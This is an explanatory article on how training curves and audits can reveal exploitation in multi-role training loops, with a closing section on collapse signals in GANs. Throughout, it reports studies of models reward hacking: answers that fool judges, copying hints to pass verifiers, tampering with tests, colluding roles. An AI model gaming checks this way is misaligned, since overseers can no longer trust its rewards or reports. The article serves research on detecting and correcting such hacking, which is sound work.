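# Training curves as an early warning of exploitation in multi-role training loops

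## What is a multi-role training loop, and when is one role exploiting another?

A multi-role training loop trains AI systems in two or more roles that produce each other's data or rewards. One model may write mathematics problems while another solves them, or one may write answers while another grades them. Developers build such loops because problems, grades and software tests written by people are costly and limited, and a loop keeps producing new ones as its models improve. The approach predates language models. Programs learned checkers and backgammon by playing against themselves, and generative adversarial networks, introduced in 2014, train one network to produce images that a second network cannot tell from real ones.

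The reward in such a loop is only as trustworthy as the role that produces it. If a grader has a blind spot, the model under training can collect reward there, and its grades go up while its mathematics stays where it was. Exploitation means that one role raises its training reward through a flaw in another role, without the gain in the intended task that the reward stands for. It is the multi-role form of reward hacking, in which training reward rises while performance on the intended task stays flat or falls. (Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, use a stricter definition, under which correctness has to fall. RLVR is reinforcement learning with rewards from automatic checks.)

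Engineers can detect exploitation by measuring held-out performance, which means results on tests that no role trains on and that are scored independently of the loop. Someone has to build these tests, and running them takes time. Training curves require no extra work and update at every step, so it would be useful if they showed signs of exploitation before the tests did.

### How a language model learns from rewards

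A language model writes text one token at a time (a token is a word or part of one), drawing each token from a probability distribution. Reinforcement learning shifts those probabilities toward text that earns reward. Most of the language-model loops below use a method called Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which runs as follows:

1. The model writes a group of answers to the same prompt, often 8 or 16 of them.
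2. Some scorer gives each answer a reward.
3. The algorithm compares each reward with the group's average.
4. An update to the model's weights makes the above-average answers more probable and the below-average ones less so.

The comparison in step 3 yields a number called the advantage. For an answer $i$ with reward $r_i$ it is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - m}{s}$$

where $m$ is the group's average reward and $s$ is the standard deviation of its rewards, a measure of how widely they vary.

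Suppose one answer out of four is right and gets a reward of 1, while the others get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so the right answer gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. If all four get the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt, whether the answers were all right or all wrong.

The procedure is the same regardless of where the rewards come from, which can be a comparison with a known solution or another model that is also learning.

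### Four common loops

In a problem-setter and solver loop, one role writes tasks for the other. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, built one for formal mathematics, where a program called Lean checks every proof. The solver makes eight attempts at each problem. The setter gets no reward if all eight fail or if the problem is among the easiest 30% of its batch. Otherwise, its reward is one minus the solve rate, multiplied by a quality score from a third model that does not learn. The solver cannot get a false proof past Lean, so the weak point of this design is the setter, which can write problems that are suitably hard but useless.

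In an answerer and judge loop, one role produces answers and the other, a learned scorer, judges them. In *RL Tango* (2025), a generator writes step-by-step solutions and a verifier marks each step. The generator's reward depends on those marks and on whether its final answer matches the known one. The verifier earns reward when its overall verdict is correct. Other loops of this type have no known answers, so the judge's score is the only reward.

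Attacker and defender loops set the two rewards against each other. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) trains an attacker to rewrite harmful requests so that a defender model complies, and trains the defender to refuse them while still answering harmless ones. A separate safety model does the scoring. The attacker's reward is the negative of the defender's, plus a term for correct formatting, so the two reward curves should roughly mirror each other. *Code-A1* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea to programming by rewarding a tester more when candidate programs fail its tests and a coder more when they pass.

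The generator and discriminator loop comes from image generation. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) applies it to text, training a small "student" model to imitate a stronger "teacher" when only the teacher's written answers are available. The discriminator learns to score the teacher's answers above the student's, and its score is the student's reward.

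In adversarial distillation, the standard for scoring answers changes as the student trains. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues, 2026) shows that an ideal discriminator scores an answer by the logarithm of its probability under the teacher divided by its probability under the student. Suppose the teacher gives answers of type A 80% of the time and type B 20%, and the student does the reverse. The ideal score then puts A ahead of B by ln 16, or about 2.8. Once the student matches the teacher, that lead falls to zero, even though the student has improved as much as it can. A reward of 0.8 at step 100 therefore doesn't represent the same performance as a reward of 0.8 at step 500.

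### Simultaneous and alternating updates

Roles can learn at the same time or take turns. *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026) updates its problem-setter and solver jointly at every step; the two are one model with different prompts. Wen and colleagues instead freeze the attacker and train the defender for a block of steps, then swap the two. *RL Tango* also trains its roles in alternating blocks. A phase switch is the moment when one role freezes and another starts to learn.

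Some loops fall in between. Ye and colleagues update the student and then the discriminator on every batch, so the roles alternate, but each phase lasts a single update, which is too short to appear as a separate stretch on a chart.

Mathematicians have compared alternating and simultaneous updates in simple two-player games with smooth payoffs. Zhang, Wang and colleagues proved in *Near-optimal Local Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent for Minimax Optimization* (2021) that, for one well-behaved class of games, alternating updates converge much faster near the solution. They also noted that practitioners mostly use alternating updates while theorists mostly analyse simultaneous ones. *Fundamental Benefit of Alternating Updates in Minimax Optimization* (2024) examines whether the advantage also holds far from the solution. Language models are very different from these games,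 so the results support little more than an expectation that the two schemes will produce different curves.

The partner is fixed during a training phase, so a sustained rise in reward means that the learning role has become better at scoring against that particular partner, through skill or exploitation. If both roles update simultaneously, reward may stay flat even while both are changing fast.

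### Three forms of exploitation

In the simplest form of exploitation, one role earns reward through a flaw in another. For example, a judge might give high marks to any answer ending in "I have checked this twice". The answerer learns to add the sentence, and its reward climbs while its sums stay as wrong as before. *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (2026) documents a real case on a test of grade-school mathematics. After self-play, the judge passed 94% of answers, up from 72%, while true accuracy went from 20.9% to 20.2%. A judge that stops learning is easy to exploit. When Ye and colleagues trained a student against a frozen discriminator, it began to hack the reward after about 300 steps, with answers of up to 1,300 tokens that looked little like the teacher's. When the discriminator kept learning, they saw no sign of hacking over thousands of steps.

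In collusion, both roles' rewards rise together while the task fails. Suppose a coder and a tester each earn a point whenever the code passes. The tester writes tests that check only whether the program returns a number, the coder writes programs that return zero, and both score perfectly. Neither role has to plan this, since training reinforces whatever earns reward. The risk is greatest when one model plays both parts. As *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) explains, if the same weights produce the answers and the grades, reward can rise because the answers get better or because the grading gets more lenient, and the training objective does not distinguish between the two. *$V_1$* (2026) describes a variant, the "Empty Solution Loop", in which a model drifts toward blank or trivially wrong answers because these are easy to judge correctly. *Sci-CoE* (2026) warns that verifiers rewarded for agreement can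 become format checks that nearly everything passes. Some of these accounts argue for a safeguard without fully documenting a failed run, although *Soft-SVeRL* did find that self-grading without stabilisation can lower task performance.

The third form is starvation, in which one role cuts off the other's learning signal. Suppose a setter earns one point for every failed attempt and poses the problem "A train leaves at noon. When does it arrive?" All eight of the solver's attempts fail, so all eight advantages are zero, and the solver learns nothing while the setter gets full marks. Bailey and colleagues prevent this by giving the setter nothing for an unsolved problem. With one choice of training algorithm, however, their setter lost its own learning signal. The solver became almost deterministic and solved each problem either every time or never. Both outcomes earn the setter nothing, so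 the setter stopped learning. No role profited, so this was a stall rather than exploitation, but the loss of signal is the same.

Designers of adversarial loops guard against starvation by keeping the roles evenly matched. Wang and colleagues note that a weak tester inflates the coder's rewards, while a very strong one writes tests too difficult for the coder to learn from. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) updates its discriminator only when its accuracy on fresh samples drops below a threshold.

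### The curves that engineers log

Standard training software records a few quantities for each role trained by reinforcement learning. For a discriminator, it usually records loss and accuracy instead.

| Curve | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Reward | Average score of the role's outputs at that step |
| Reward spread within a group | How much the scores of answers to the same prompt differ |
| Policy entropy | How spread out the next-token probabilities are, in nats |
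| KL divergence from the starting model | How far the token probabilities have moved since training began |
| Gradient norm | How strongly the latest batch pushes on the weights |

A model's next-token entropy is 0 nats when it puts all its probability on one token and 0.69 nats when it splits the probability evenly between two. KL divergence is zero when two models give identical probabilities and grows as their probabilities become more different.

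The curve labels need careful reading. In Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer*, the documentation of a widely used training library, the "reward_std" curve covers the whole batch, and a separate curve shows the share of prompts whose answers all scored the same. The library logs KL divergence only if the user turns on a KL penalty, which is off by default, so many runs will lack that curve. RLinf's *Training Metrics* lists an "approximate KL" that compares the model before and after an update, so it measures how fast the model is changing, not how far it has moved from its starting point.

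One of these manuals, verl-omni's *Training Metrics*, already describes an early warning, though for diffusion models. The average spread within groups typically declines before the share of groups with no spread rises sharply. This decline predicts that learning will stall, but spread also vanishes when training succeeds and every answer is right.

All five quantities are measured inside the loop, and together with the samples, losses and weights they make up the training record. The record contains information about true correctness only if some reward in the loop already depends on it, or if someone carries out an audit, in which a source outside the loop checks some training outputs against the truth. Moya and colleagues have proved limits on what can be established from a record without audits.

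### What counts as an early warning

A useful warning fires before held-out performance falls in most runs that go wrong, and rarely fires in runs that do not. When few runs go wrong, even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Lead time is the number of training steps from the alarm to the fall in held-out performance, and it is negative if the alarm comes after the fall.

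The example below uses invented numbers for an answerer and a judge. The answerer's reward is the share of its answers that the judge accepts. The judge gets a reward when its verdict matches the majority of its own repeated verdicts.

| Step | Answerer's reward | Judge's reward | Training answers correct (audit) | Held-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| 100 | 0.62 | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
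| 200 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| 300 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.39 | 0.38 |
| 400 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.27 |

Both reward columns climb smoothly. Held-out accuracy improves a little, levels off, and has clearly dropped by step 300. An alarm set to fire when the answerer's reward passes 0.9 would fire at step 400, a lead time of −100 steps. It would also fire in a healthy run where accuracy had risen along with reward. The reward-truth gap works better. It is the rate at which the loop accepts outputs minus the rate at which they are correct. The gap goes from 0.08 to 0.15 to 0.27, so an alarm set at 0.25 fires at step 200 and gives 100 steps of warning. But computing the gap requires the audit column, which logging inside the loop can't supply.

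Lead time also depends on which held-out test one picks. Pu and colleagues trained a setter and solver on short Python programs and let a varying share of invalid programs through their filter. With 5% let through, the gap between the solver's reward and its true accuracy on training problems was 0.44, against 0.16 with a strict filter, while accuracy on validation problems of the same kind was nearly the same (0.668 against 0.674). With 40% let through, validation accuracy had collapsed to 0.004, but the score on a broader mix of tests was still slightly above its starting level. An alarm could therefore come after the narrow test score has fallen but before the broad one has. These figures compare separate runs late in training, so they don't measure lead time. They show that a gap can open with less corruption than it takes to ruin test scores, but not whether the gap opens first within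 a single run.

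## Can the training record alone show that exploitation is happening?

Moya and colleagues proved that, in general, engineers can't determine the reward-truth gap from the logs without an audit. If true correctness never influences a reward, a run full of exploitation can leave the same record as a clean one. Training curves can still help, but only if someone has already checked similar runs against the truth.

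### How reward can rise while correctness falls

The proof concerns one model trained against a fixed verifier, meaning any checker that accepts an answer (reward 1) or rejects it (reward 0). The verifier never rejects a correct answer. An accepted wrong answer counts as a hack. Two quantities then describe the state of training:

- The acceptance rate $p$ is the share of all answers that the verifier accepts. It equals the average reward, so it is what the reward curve plots.
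- The hacked share $q$ is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. No logged curve plots it.

Correct answers make up $p(1-q)$ of the total and hacks make up $pq$, which is also the reward-truth gap. Suppose that $p$ and $q$ both rise:

| | Start | End |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance rate $p$ | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Hacked share $q$ | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Correct answers $p(1-q)$ | 0.54 | 0.48 |
| Reward-truth gap $pq$ | 0.06 | 0.32 |

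Reward has gone up by a third while correctness has dropped six points. If $q$ had risen only to 0.30, correctness would have improved to 0.56, with the same reward curve. The rate of change of correctness is

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,p(1-q) = (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt} - p\,\frac{dq}{dt}$$

The first term is the correctness gained as the verifier accepts more answers. The second is the correctness lost as more of the accepted answers are wrong. Correctness falls when

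$$p\,\frac{dq}{dt} > (1-q)\frac{dp}{dt}$$

Moya and colleagues proved that, in an idealised version of training with exact gradients and infinitely small steps, a run contains a period in which reward rises while correctness falls if and only if this inequality holds at some moment.

### Why the hacked share grows

The verifier pays the same for a hack as for a correct answer, so it isn't obvious why training should favour hacks. Write $s_G$, $s_H$ and $s_N$ for the directions in weight space that most increase the log-probability of correct, hacked and rejected answers. The log-odds of a hack among accepted answers, $z = \ln\frac{q}{1-q}$, then change at the rate

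$$\frac{dz}{dt} = p(1-p)\left[(s_H - s_G)\cdot(s_G - s_N) + q\,\lVert s_H - s_G\rVert^2\right]$$

The term with $q$ is hack bias, which is never negative. Every accepted answer shifts the weights toward similar answers, so the more hacks are accepted, the further the weights shift toward hacks.

The other term, correctness-to-hack leakage, is positive when the change that favours correct answers over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct answers. For example, if rejected answers ramble, correct ones are fairly tidy and hacks are the tidiest, a model that learns tidiness from its correct answers will drift toward hacks. Leakage can also be negative and hold hacking back, for instance if correct answers show their working and hacks don't.

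In the simplest case, a model has three possible answers, one of each kind, and a separate adjustable weight for each. Leakage is then −1 and hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if hacks already make up more than half of accepted answers. Language models share weights across answers, so for them the threshold can be anywhere.

Moya and colleagues simulated this with eight prompts and 48 possible answers to each. All runs started with two-thirds of answers accepted. Correctness improved throughout when the starting hacked share was 0.1, rose and then fell when it was 0.3, and fell from the start when it was 0.5. They also kept the starting $p$ and $q$ fixed and changed only the features of the rejected answers. Depending on those features, correctness fell early, fell late or kept improving. Reward rose in all of these runs.

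### Why no alarm can separate the two cases

In the proof, the training record includes every prompt, answer, reward, weight and gradient, plus anything computable from them. Suppose a judge accepts both long and short answers. All the accepted answers are correct in world A, but the short ones are wrong in world B. A training run starts in each world with the same weights and random seed.

1. Both runs draw the same prompt and write the same answer.
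2. The judge doesn't consult the truth, so it gives the same reward.
3. The same reward produces the same update, so the two models are still identical.
4. The next step begins from identical models, and so on to the end of training.

The two logs are identical, so an alarm that uses only the log goes off in both worlds or in neither. Logs vary across random seeds, but they have the same distribution in both worlds, so the alarm's detection rate in B equals its false-alarm rate in A. For example, an alarm that catches 90% of hacked runs in B also goes off in 90% of clean runs in A.

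Even if we know that hacks exist, we can't tell from the log which accepted answers are hacks. In another world, C, the long answers are wrong and the short ones are right. B and C both contain hacks and produce the same log, but any guess about a particular accepted answer is right in one world and wrong in the other, so no rule based on the log can guarantee an error rate below one half.

The same swap means that no repair is guaranteed to work. An update that makes short answers rarer removes hacks in B but correct answers in C. This problem affects any penalty computed only from the model and the judge, including the common penalty on KL divergence from the starting model.

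Anyone who spots the mistake in "7 × 8 = 54" in a log is using knowledge of multiplication from outside the log, which makes the reading an audit. Moya and colleagues state that their result rules out a guarantee across all possible worlds, and that knowledge of the task can exclude some of those worlds. The limit matters most where a reader can learn little from a quick reading, as with a long proof or a large program.

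One curve, the KL divergence from the starting model, supports a limited guarantee. If the divergence is $K$ nats, measured over whole answers, then the share of answers that are hacks has changed by at most $\sqrt{K/2}$. For $K = 0.02$, that is 10 percentage points. At 2 nats, the bound reaches 100 points and is useless. A 400-token answer reaches 2 nats with an average of only 0.005 nats per token. Using the bound also requires an audit to measure the starting model's hack rate.

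### What changes when the judge is learning too

The proof assumes a fixed verifier, no false rejections and no outside feedback about correctness. Real verifiers do reject correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers accept on average only 86% to 93% of correct mathematics answers. One language-model verifier had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2% on a set of competition problems.

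False rejections add possible scenarios without ruling any out, so the limit still applies, but they distort the reward-truth gap. If half of a model's answers are right, a verifier with those error rates accepts 59% of them. The gap is only 9 points, although 29% of the accepted answers are wrong, because the false rejections offset some of the false acceptances. An audit should therefore also sample some rejected answers.

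Multi-role loops also break the assumption of a fixed verifier. The paper doesn't cover this case, but its argument extends to it. Suppose the judge also learns, with a reward for agreeing with the majority of its own verdicts, and its weights are included in the record. From the same start and seed, both worlds produce the same answers, verdicts and updates to both roles. The logs still match because true correctness doesn't affect training. The same holds for any number of learning roles, provided that no role's data or reward depends on true correctness. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026) calls such loops "epistemically closed" and contrasts them with self-play in games, where the rules decide who has won.

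The argument fails if one role is trained with true labels. In *RL Tango*, the verifier's reward depends on known answers, so the log would be different if different answers were correct. The verifier's reward curve therefore carries information about correctness, but only about what the labels cover. A faulty step that happens to lead to the right final answer can't be detected from them. *Soft-SVeRL* trains its verifier partly on a fixed set of examples with known labels. As long as those labels stayed the same, the log would be the same whether the model's new answers were right or wrong.

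A loop with several judges provides a little more evidence. *No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) points out that when two judges disagree about whether an answer is correct, at least one of them must be wrong, even if the true answer is unknown. But the disagreement doesn't show which judge is wrong, and judges that agree may both be making the same mistake.

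Loops without true labels can also work well. *CoVerRL* (2026) trains a generator and a verifier on labels taken from majority votes, and both improved in tests. In one model, the rewards for every role stayed more than 90% accurate. That figure can't be calculated from the log alone, because it requires a comparison with true answers.

### Why curves can still be useful

The impossibility proof compares worlds that differ only in what is true. Actual runs that go wrong may also differ from healthy ones in ways that appear in the log, and developers can learn from past audits which differences are signs of trouble. Suppose a laboratory has audited 100 runs, of which 20 went wrong, and a certain dip in a training curve appeared in 16 of the 20 bad runs and 8 of the 80 good ones. If a new run of the same kind shows the dip, the chance that it is going wrong rises from 20% to 67%, because 16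 of the 24 audited runs with the dip went wrong. This estimate relies on the earlier audits for its information about correctness, and it is accurate only to the extent that the new run resembles the audited ones.

Researchers can produce such reference runs deliberately. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trains a 4-billion-parameter model against weakened verifiers and also scores every answer with an exact verifier that doesn't affect the reward. Researchers can see the gap between the weakened and exact verifiers' scores at each step, alongside the ordinary training curves.

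In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tested several methods that reward a model for confidence or for agreement among its own answers. With every method, performance first rose and then fell, and the timing of the collapse depended more on the model's prior knowledge than on engineering choices. They attribute this to the training reinforcing answers the model is already confident in, which helps when those answers tend to be right and does damage when they don't. Rising agreement could therefore accompany improvement in one model and decline in another, so a warning threshold tuned on the first may fail on the second.

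Some early signs are visible only to someone who has the true answers. In *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026), a model trained on its own majority votes improved at first and then deteriorated rapidly. The accuracy of those votes had been falling before the sharp decline, but measuring it requires the true answers.

### How many audits it takes

Each audit rules out every world that disagrees with its result. If an auditor draws $n$ accepted answers at random and checks them without error, the chance of finding at least one hack is

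$$1-(1-q)^n$$

When 5% of accepted answers are hacks, 59 audits find at least one with 95% probability.

| Hacked share $q$ | Audits for a 95% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 10% | 29 | 44 |
| 20% | 14 | 21 |

These numbers are small compared with the thousands of answers that a training run produces, but finding one hack is only a weak warning, because most verifiers accept a few wrong answers from the first step. A useful warning has to detect a rise in $q$. For a rise from 0.10 to 0.15 to stand out by two standard errors, the auditor needs about 350 audits at each point.

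The formula also assumes independent draws. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between checker failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though shared difficulty may explain part of it. At that correlation, 59 audits taken in groups of eight estimate a rate about as precisely as roughly a dozen independent audits, so auditing one answer per prompt is better. A single audit before training is also not enough. In one study Gupta and Joshi review, a verifier correctly rejected 68% of wrong answers from a weak generator but only 17% of those from a stronger one.

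### Using audits to correct the training

Moya and colleagues also feed audit results back into training, with a method they call projected audit correction. They use the audited hacks to estimate the direction in weight space that makes hacks more likely. They remove the part that lies along the reward gradient, then subtract the remainder from the model's update. To a first approximation, acceptance keeps growing as before, so any fall in hacks must come with a rise in correct answers.

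The test used a small language model, Qwen2-0.5B. The task is to turn six digits into twelve by following a table of replacements, and the verifier checks only the last two digits. Every prompt includes a hint that ends in the correct two digits but is wrong earlier, so copying the hint is a hack that passes the verifier with a wrong answer. Initial training on examples taught the model to solve some prompts, copy the hint on some and fail on others. GRPO then ran for 20 rounds. The figures are averages over five runs, except those for the starting model.

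| | Accepted | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Before GRPO | 69.5% | 30.5% |
| GRPO, no audits | 99.4% | 2.2% |
| Projected correction, all accepted answers audited | 98.9% | 97.2% |
| Projected correction, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 95.2% |
| Correction without projection, a quarter audited | 99.5% | 96.1% |

Reward ends at about 99% in all four trained versions, while correctness ranges from 2% to 97%. Auditing a quarter of accepted answers took an average of 72 audits per run, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection sped up learning but gave no advantage by the end. With full auditing, correctness at round 5 was 85% with the projection and 66% without it. The model could already solve the task, so the audits only had to influence which of two existing behaviours it used.

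The projected version did badly in a harder test in *Audit Where Hacks Pay* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026). The models wrote code and could cheat by tampering with the test or the target. In one of the two environments, the original rule broke the model within one step. With an adapted version, hacks grew from about 25% of answers to 65%, compared with 15% without the projection (one run each). Li, Wang and colleagues point out that the method leaves the hack's reward in place, so every GRPO step still reinforces the hack.

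Li and colleagues had more success by giving each caught hack a lower reward than an honest failure and auditing the groups with the fewest passing answers first. They chose this order because GRPO reinforces a hack most strongly when few other answers in its group pass. In a group of 16, a hack has an advantage of 3.75 if it is the only answer that passes and 0.56 if it is one of twelve. On programming problems, this method brought hacking close to zero within about ten steps. Auditing the same fraction of passing answers at random left the hacking rate at 46% to 56%, about the same as with no audits (53%).

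Targeted audits, however, give a poor estimate of $q$. Early in training, they found hacks in 55% to 63% of the answers checked, compared with 44% to 46% when groups were chosen at random. A laboratory that wants to measure $q$ as well as make corrections needs a separate random sample for the measurement.

The programming runs also show a problem with defining a warning by its lead time over a fall in accuracy. After training with audits of randomly chosen groups, about half or more of the model's answers to held-out problems were hacks, compared with at most 0.3% after training with targeted audits. Held-out accuracy did not detectably differ between the two, because the hacks mostly replaced answers that would have been wrong anyway, so an engineer who waited for accuracy to fall would have missed the hacking.

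When the verifier is also a learning role, its training data can include audit results. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) describes a small experiment in which a learned verifier picks the 32 most promising of 512 programs, a computer runs them, and the verifier retrains on the results. Over ten rounds, the true reward of its top choices rose from 0.154 to 0.306. With a frozen verifier, it fell to 0.125.

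All these methods need correct audits. Li and colleagues assume a reliable strong verifier and warn that one with blind spots would push the model toward those blind spots. The measured gap could then shrink to zero while the model kept receiving reward for wrong answers.

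## What signs of coming collapse were found in generative adversarial networks?

Training a generative adversarial network (GAN) often ends in mode collapse, where the generator comes to produce only a few kinds of output, or in full training collapse, where its images turn into nonsense. From 2018 onward, several groups searched the weights, gradients and losses of training runs for early signs of collapse. They found measurements that separate good runs from bad ones, but most change at about the same time as the images get worse, and none has a warning threshold that works across models. In *An In-Depth Review and Analysis of Mode Collapse in Generative Adversarial Networks*, Barsha and Eberle still find gaps in the methods for preventing mode collapse.

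### Why the losses are hard to read

The generator $G$ turns random noise into a sample. The discriminator $D$ receives a sample $x$ and outputs $D(x)$, its estimate of the probability that $x$ is real. Both roles train on one payoff:

$$M(G,D) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\ln D(x)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}[\ln(1-D(x))]$$

The discriminator's updates raise $M$ and the generator's updates lower it. If the generated samples match the real ones, the discriminator does best by outputting 0.5 for every sample, which makes $M$ equal to −0.693.

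Suppose that half of the real images show cats and half show dogs, and the generator produces only cats. If the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything, $M$ is again −0.693, and both losses are the same as they would be with a perfect generator. A better discriminator would output 1 for dogs and 1/3 for cats, which raises $M$ to −0.477.

The losses also change for reasons unrelated to image quality. A generator's loss can rise while its images improve, because the discriminator is improving faster. Sidheekh, Aimen and colleagues trained a GAN on points that form eight clusters in a ring (*On Duality Gap as a Measure for Monitoring GAN Training*, 2020). In a successful run, the discriminator's loss fell and the generator's rose until both levelled off. The curves behaved similarly in a run with mode collapse and in one that diverged, and the diverged run had much lower average losses than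 the successful one. The survey *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) still lists the weak link between discriminator loss and visual quality as a limitation of GANs.

Researchers therefore usually judge image GANs by two scores computed with a separately trained image classifier, the Inception Score (higher is better) and the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID (lower is better). These scores are the measure of held-out performance in most of the experiments below.

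### The duality gap

One way around the moving opponent is to hold it still and ask how much each role could gain. The duality gap does this for both roles:

$$\text{DG}(G,D) = \max_{D'} M(G,D') - \min_{G'} M(G',D)$$

The first term is the payoff that the best possible discriminator would get against the current generator. The second is the payoff that would remain if the best possible generator faced the current discriminator. The gap is zero when neither role can gain by changing on its own. (It is closely related to exploitability, the measure that game researchers use.)

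In the cat example, the first term is −0.477. The second is −0.693, because no generator can change the payoff while the discriminator outputs 0.5 for everything. The gap is 0.216, which shows that the dogs are missing even though the losses don't.

Grnarova, Levy and colleagues (2018), in *A Domain Agnostic Measure for Monitoring and Evaluating GANs*, proposed the gap as a training monitor. They proved that, for networks of unlimited capacity, it is at least as large as the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the real and generated distributions, a measure of difference that is zero only when the two are identical. Nobody can search through all possible networks, so they estimate the gap as follows:

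1. Copy the discriminator and train the copy for a few hundred steps against the frozen generator.
2. Copy the generator and train that copy against the frozen discriminator.
3. Compute the payoff of each pairing on fresh data, and subtract the second from the first.

The original GAN, the copies and the final scoring each use a separate portion of the data, so that a copy cannot score well by memorising the examples used to score it.

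Grnarova and colleagues tested the estimate on three artificial datasets made of small clusters of points. They chose some learning rates that led to stable training and others that made the generator jump between clusters. These are the results at the end of training:

| Dataset | Training | Duality gap | Clusters covered | Samples near a cluster (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ring | Stable | 0.04 | 8 of 8 | 2,375 |
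| Ring | Unstable | 13 | 2 of 8 | 152 |
| Spiral | Stable | 0.14 | 20 of 20 | 1,999 |
| Spiral | Unstable | 1.22 | 1 of 20 | 1,724 |
| Grid | Stable | 0.03 | 25 of 25 | 2,370 |
| Grid | Unstable | 12.09 | 3 of 25 | 37 |

Most samples from the unstable spiral run look realistic, so someone checking them one at a time could easily miss that 19 of the 20 clusters have disappeared. But the gap is almost nine times as large as in the stable run.

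These final values don't measure lead time. The best evidence on timing comes from a GAN trained on clusters that lie on a flat surface in three-dimensional space. Its gap fell, stayed low until about step 40,000 and then began to rise. Earlier research found that this kind of GAN collapses after 50,000 steps in every run, so the rise may have begun several thousand steps before the collapse. However, Grnarova and colleagues describe the rise as reflecting the collapse and don't measure a lead time.

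A flat curve can also accompany collapse. When a generator of handwritten digits got stuck producing a single digit, the gap was steady but above zero. An alarm triggered only by a rising trend would have missed this.

The gap was also least reliable for the GAN without added stabilisation, where a warning would be most useful. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its correlation with FID was only 0.32 for that GAN, compared with at least 0.87 for three stabilised ones. The first term of the gap, which measures the generator alone, had a correlation of 0.88 for the unstabilised GAN. Grnarova and colleagues suggest that this GAN's generator may have been improving while its discriminator got worse, so a single number for both hid the generator's progress.

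### How the estimate can miss a collapse

Sidheekh and colleagues found that the estimated gap can fall to nearly zero in runs with mode collapse or divergence. This happens because the copies are trained by gradient descent, which moves the weights only where the payoff has a slope. If a failed run has settled at a point with no slope, copies that start from the same weights stay there too. Neither copy improves, so the estimate is zero even though a better discriminator or generator exists.

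Minimising $-x^2$ from $x = 0$ has the same problem. The slope there is zero, so gradient descent never moves, although every other point is lower. If it starts at $x = 0.01$ with a step size of 0.1, each step multiplies $x$ by 1.2, and $x$ reaches about 0.95 after 25 steps.

Adding a little random noise to the copies' weights before training them fixes this. At a true equilibrium, the copies drift back and the gap stays near zero, whereas at a false one they move away and the gap becomes clearly positive. On the artificial clusters, the estimate with added noise distinguished successful runs from both mode collapse and divergence. It also separated successful from diverging runs on four image datasets. Too much noise raises the gap in healthy runs as well. Sidheekh and colleagues suggest noise about as large as the standard deviation of the model's weights.

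These results seem to conflict with the large values that Grnarova and colleagues reported for failed runs. A likely reason is that their unstable generators kept jumping between clusters, so the copies always had a gradient to follow.

The perturbed gap may have the opposite weakness, which is setting off false alarms. *Combating Mode Collapse in GAN training* (Durall, Chatzimichailidis and colleagues, 2020) found that the generator remained at a saddle point (a point where moving in some directions would still lower the loss) even in runs that produced good images. The researchers question whether a GAN needs to reach an equilibrium at all. If it doesn't, the perturbed gap could be above zero in a useful model.

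Recent papers still use the gap, mostly as a measure of convergence. *Theoretical Analysis of Measure Consistency Regularization for Partially Observed Data* (2026) monitors it during training to bound how far one part of the training objective is from its optimum. *Frequency-Based Hyperparameter Selection in Games* (2026) notes that the exact gap can be infinite. For example, if the payoff is $x \cdot y$, an opponent who can choose any $y$ can win an unlimited amount whenever $x$ is not zero. The usual solution is to search only a limited region, and training the copies for a few hundred steps has a similar effect.

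*Beyond Gaussian Assumptions* (2026) splits the gap into one part for each role, which measures how much that role would gain by training further against its frozen partner. The separate parts are more useful than the sum for detecting exploitation. If a generator could gain a lot against the current discriminator, the discriminator has a weakness, even if the generator has not found it yet.

### BigGAN's search for a warning sign

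Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018), in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis*, logged a range of statistics on weights, gradients and losses in much larger models, hoping that one of them would warn of collapse. Their BigGAN models improved for a long time, then collapsed after about 150,000 to 730,000 iterations, depending on the design. Image quality went from its best to its worst within a few hundred iterations.

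The most informative signs of coming collapse were the top three singular values of each weight matrix. A weight matrix stretches its input by different factors in different directions, and the singular values are those factors. For example, a matrix that triples the first coordinate and leaves the second unchanged has singular values of 3 and 1.

Most generator layers had steady values, but in a few, typically including the first layer, the largest value grew throughout training and exploded at collapse. The discriminator's values were noisy and also grew during training, but at collapse they jumped instead of exploding. The discriminator's loss drifted toward zero during training, then shot up at collapse.

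The slow rise before the collapse also went on throughout the healthy part of training, and Brock and colleagues found no consistent level at which collapse occurred. The explosion was unmistakable, but it came when the model was already collapsing.

They then tested whether this growth caused the collapse. They held the largest singular value of the generator's matrices near a fixed number or a fixed multiple of the second largest, or reduced it whenever it exceeded a limit. This stopped the growth and sometimes improved the images slightly, but the models still collapsed, in one case after 125,000 iterations, so an alarm based on these values would have missed the collapse in the constrained runs.

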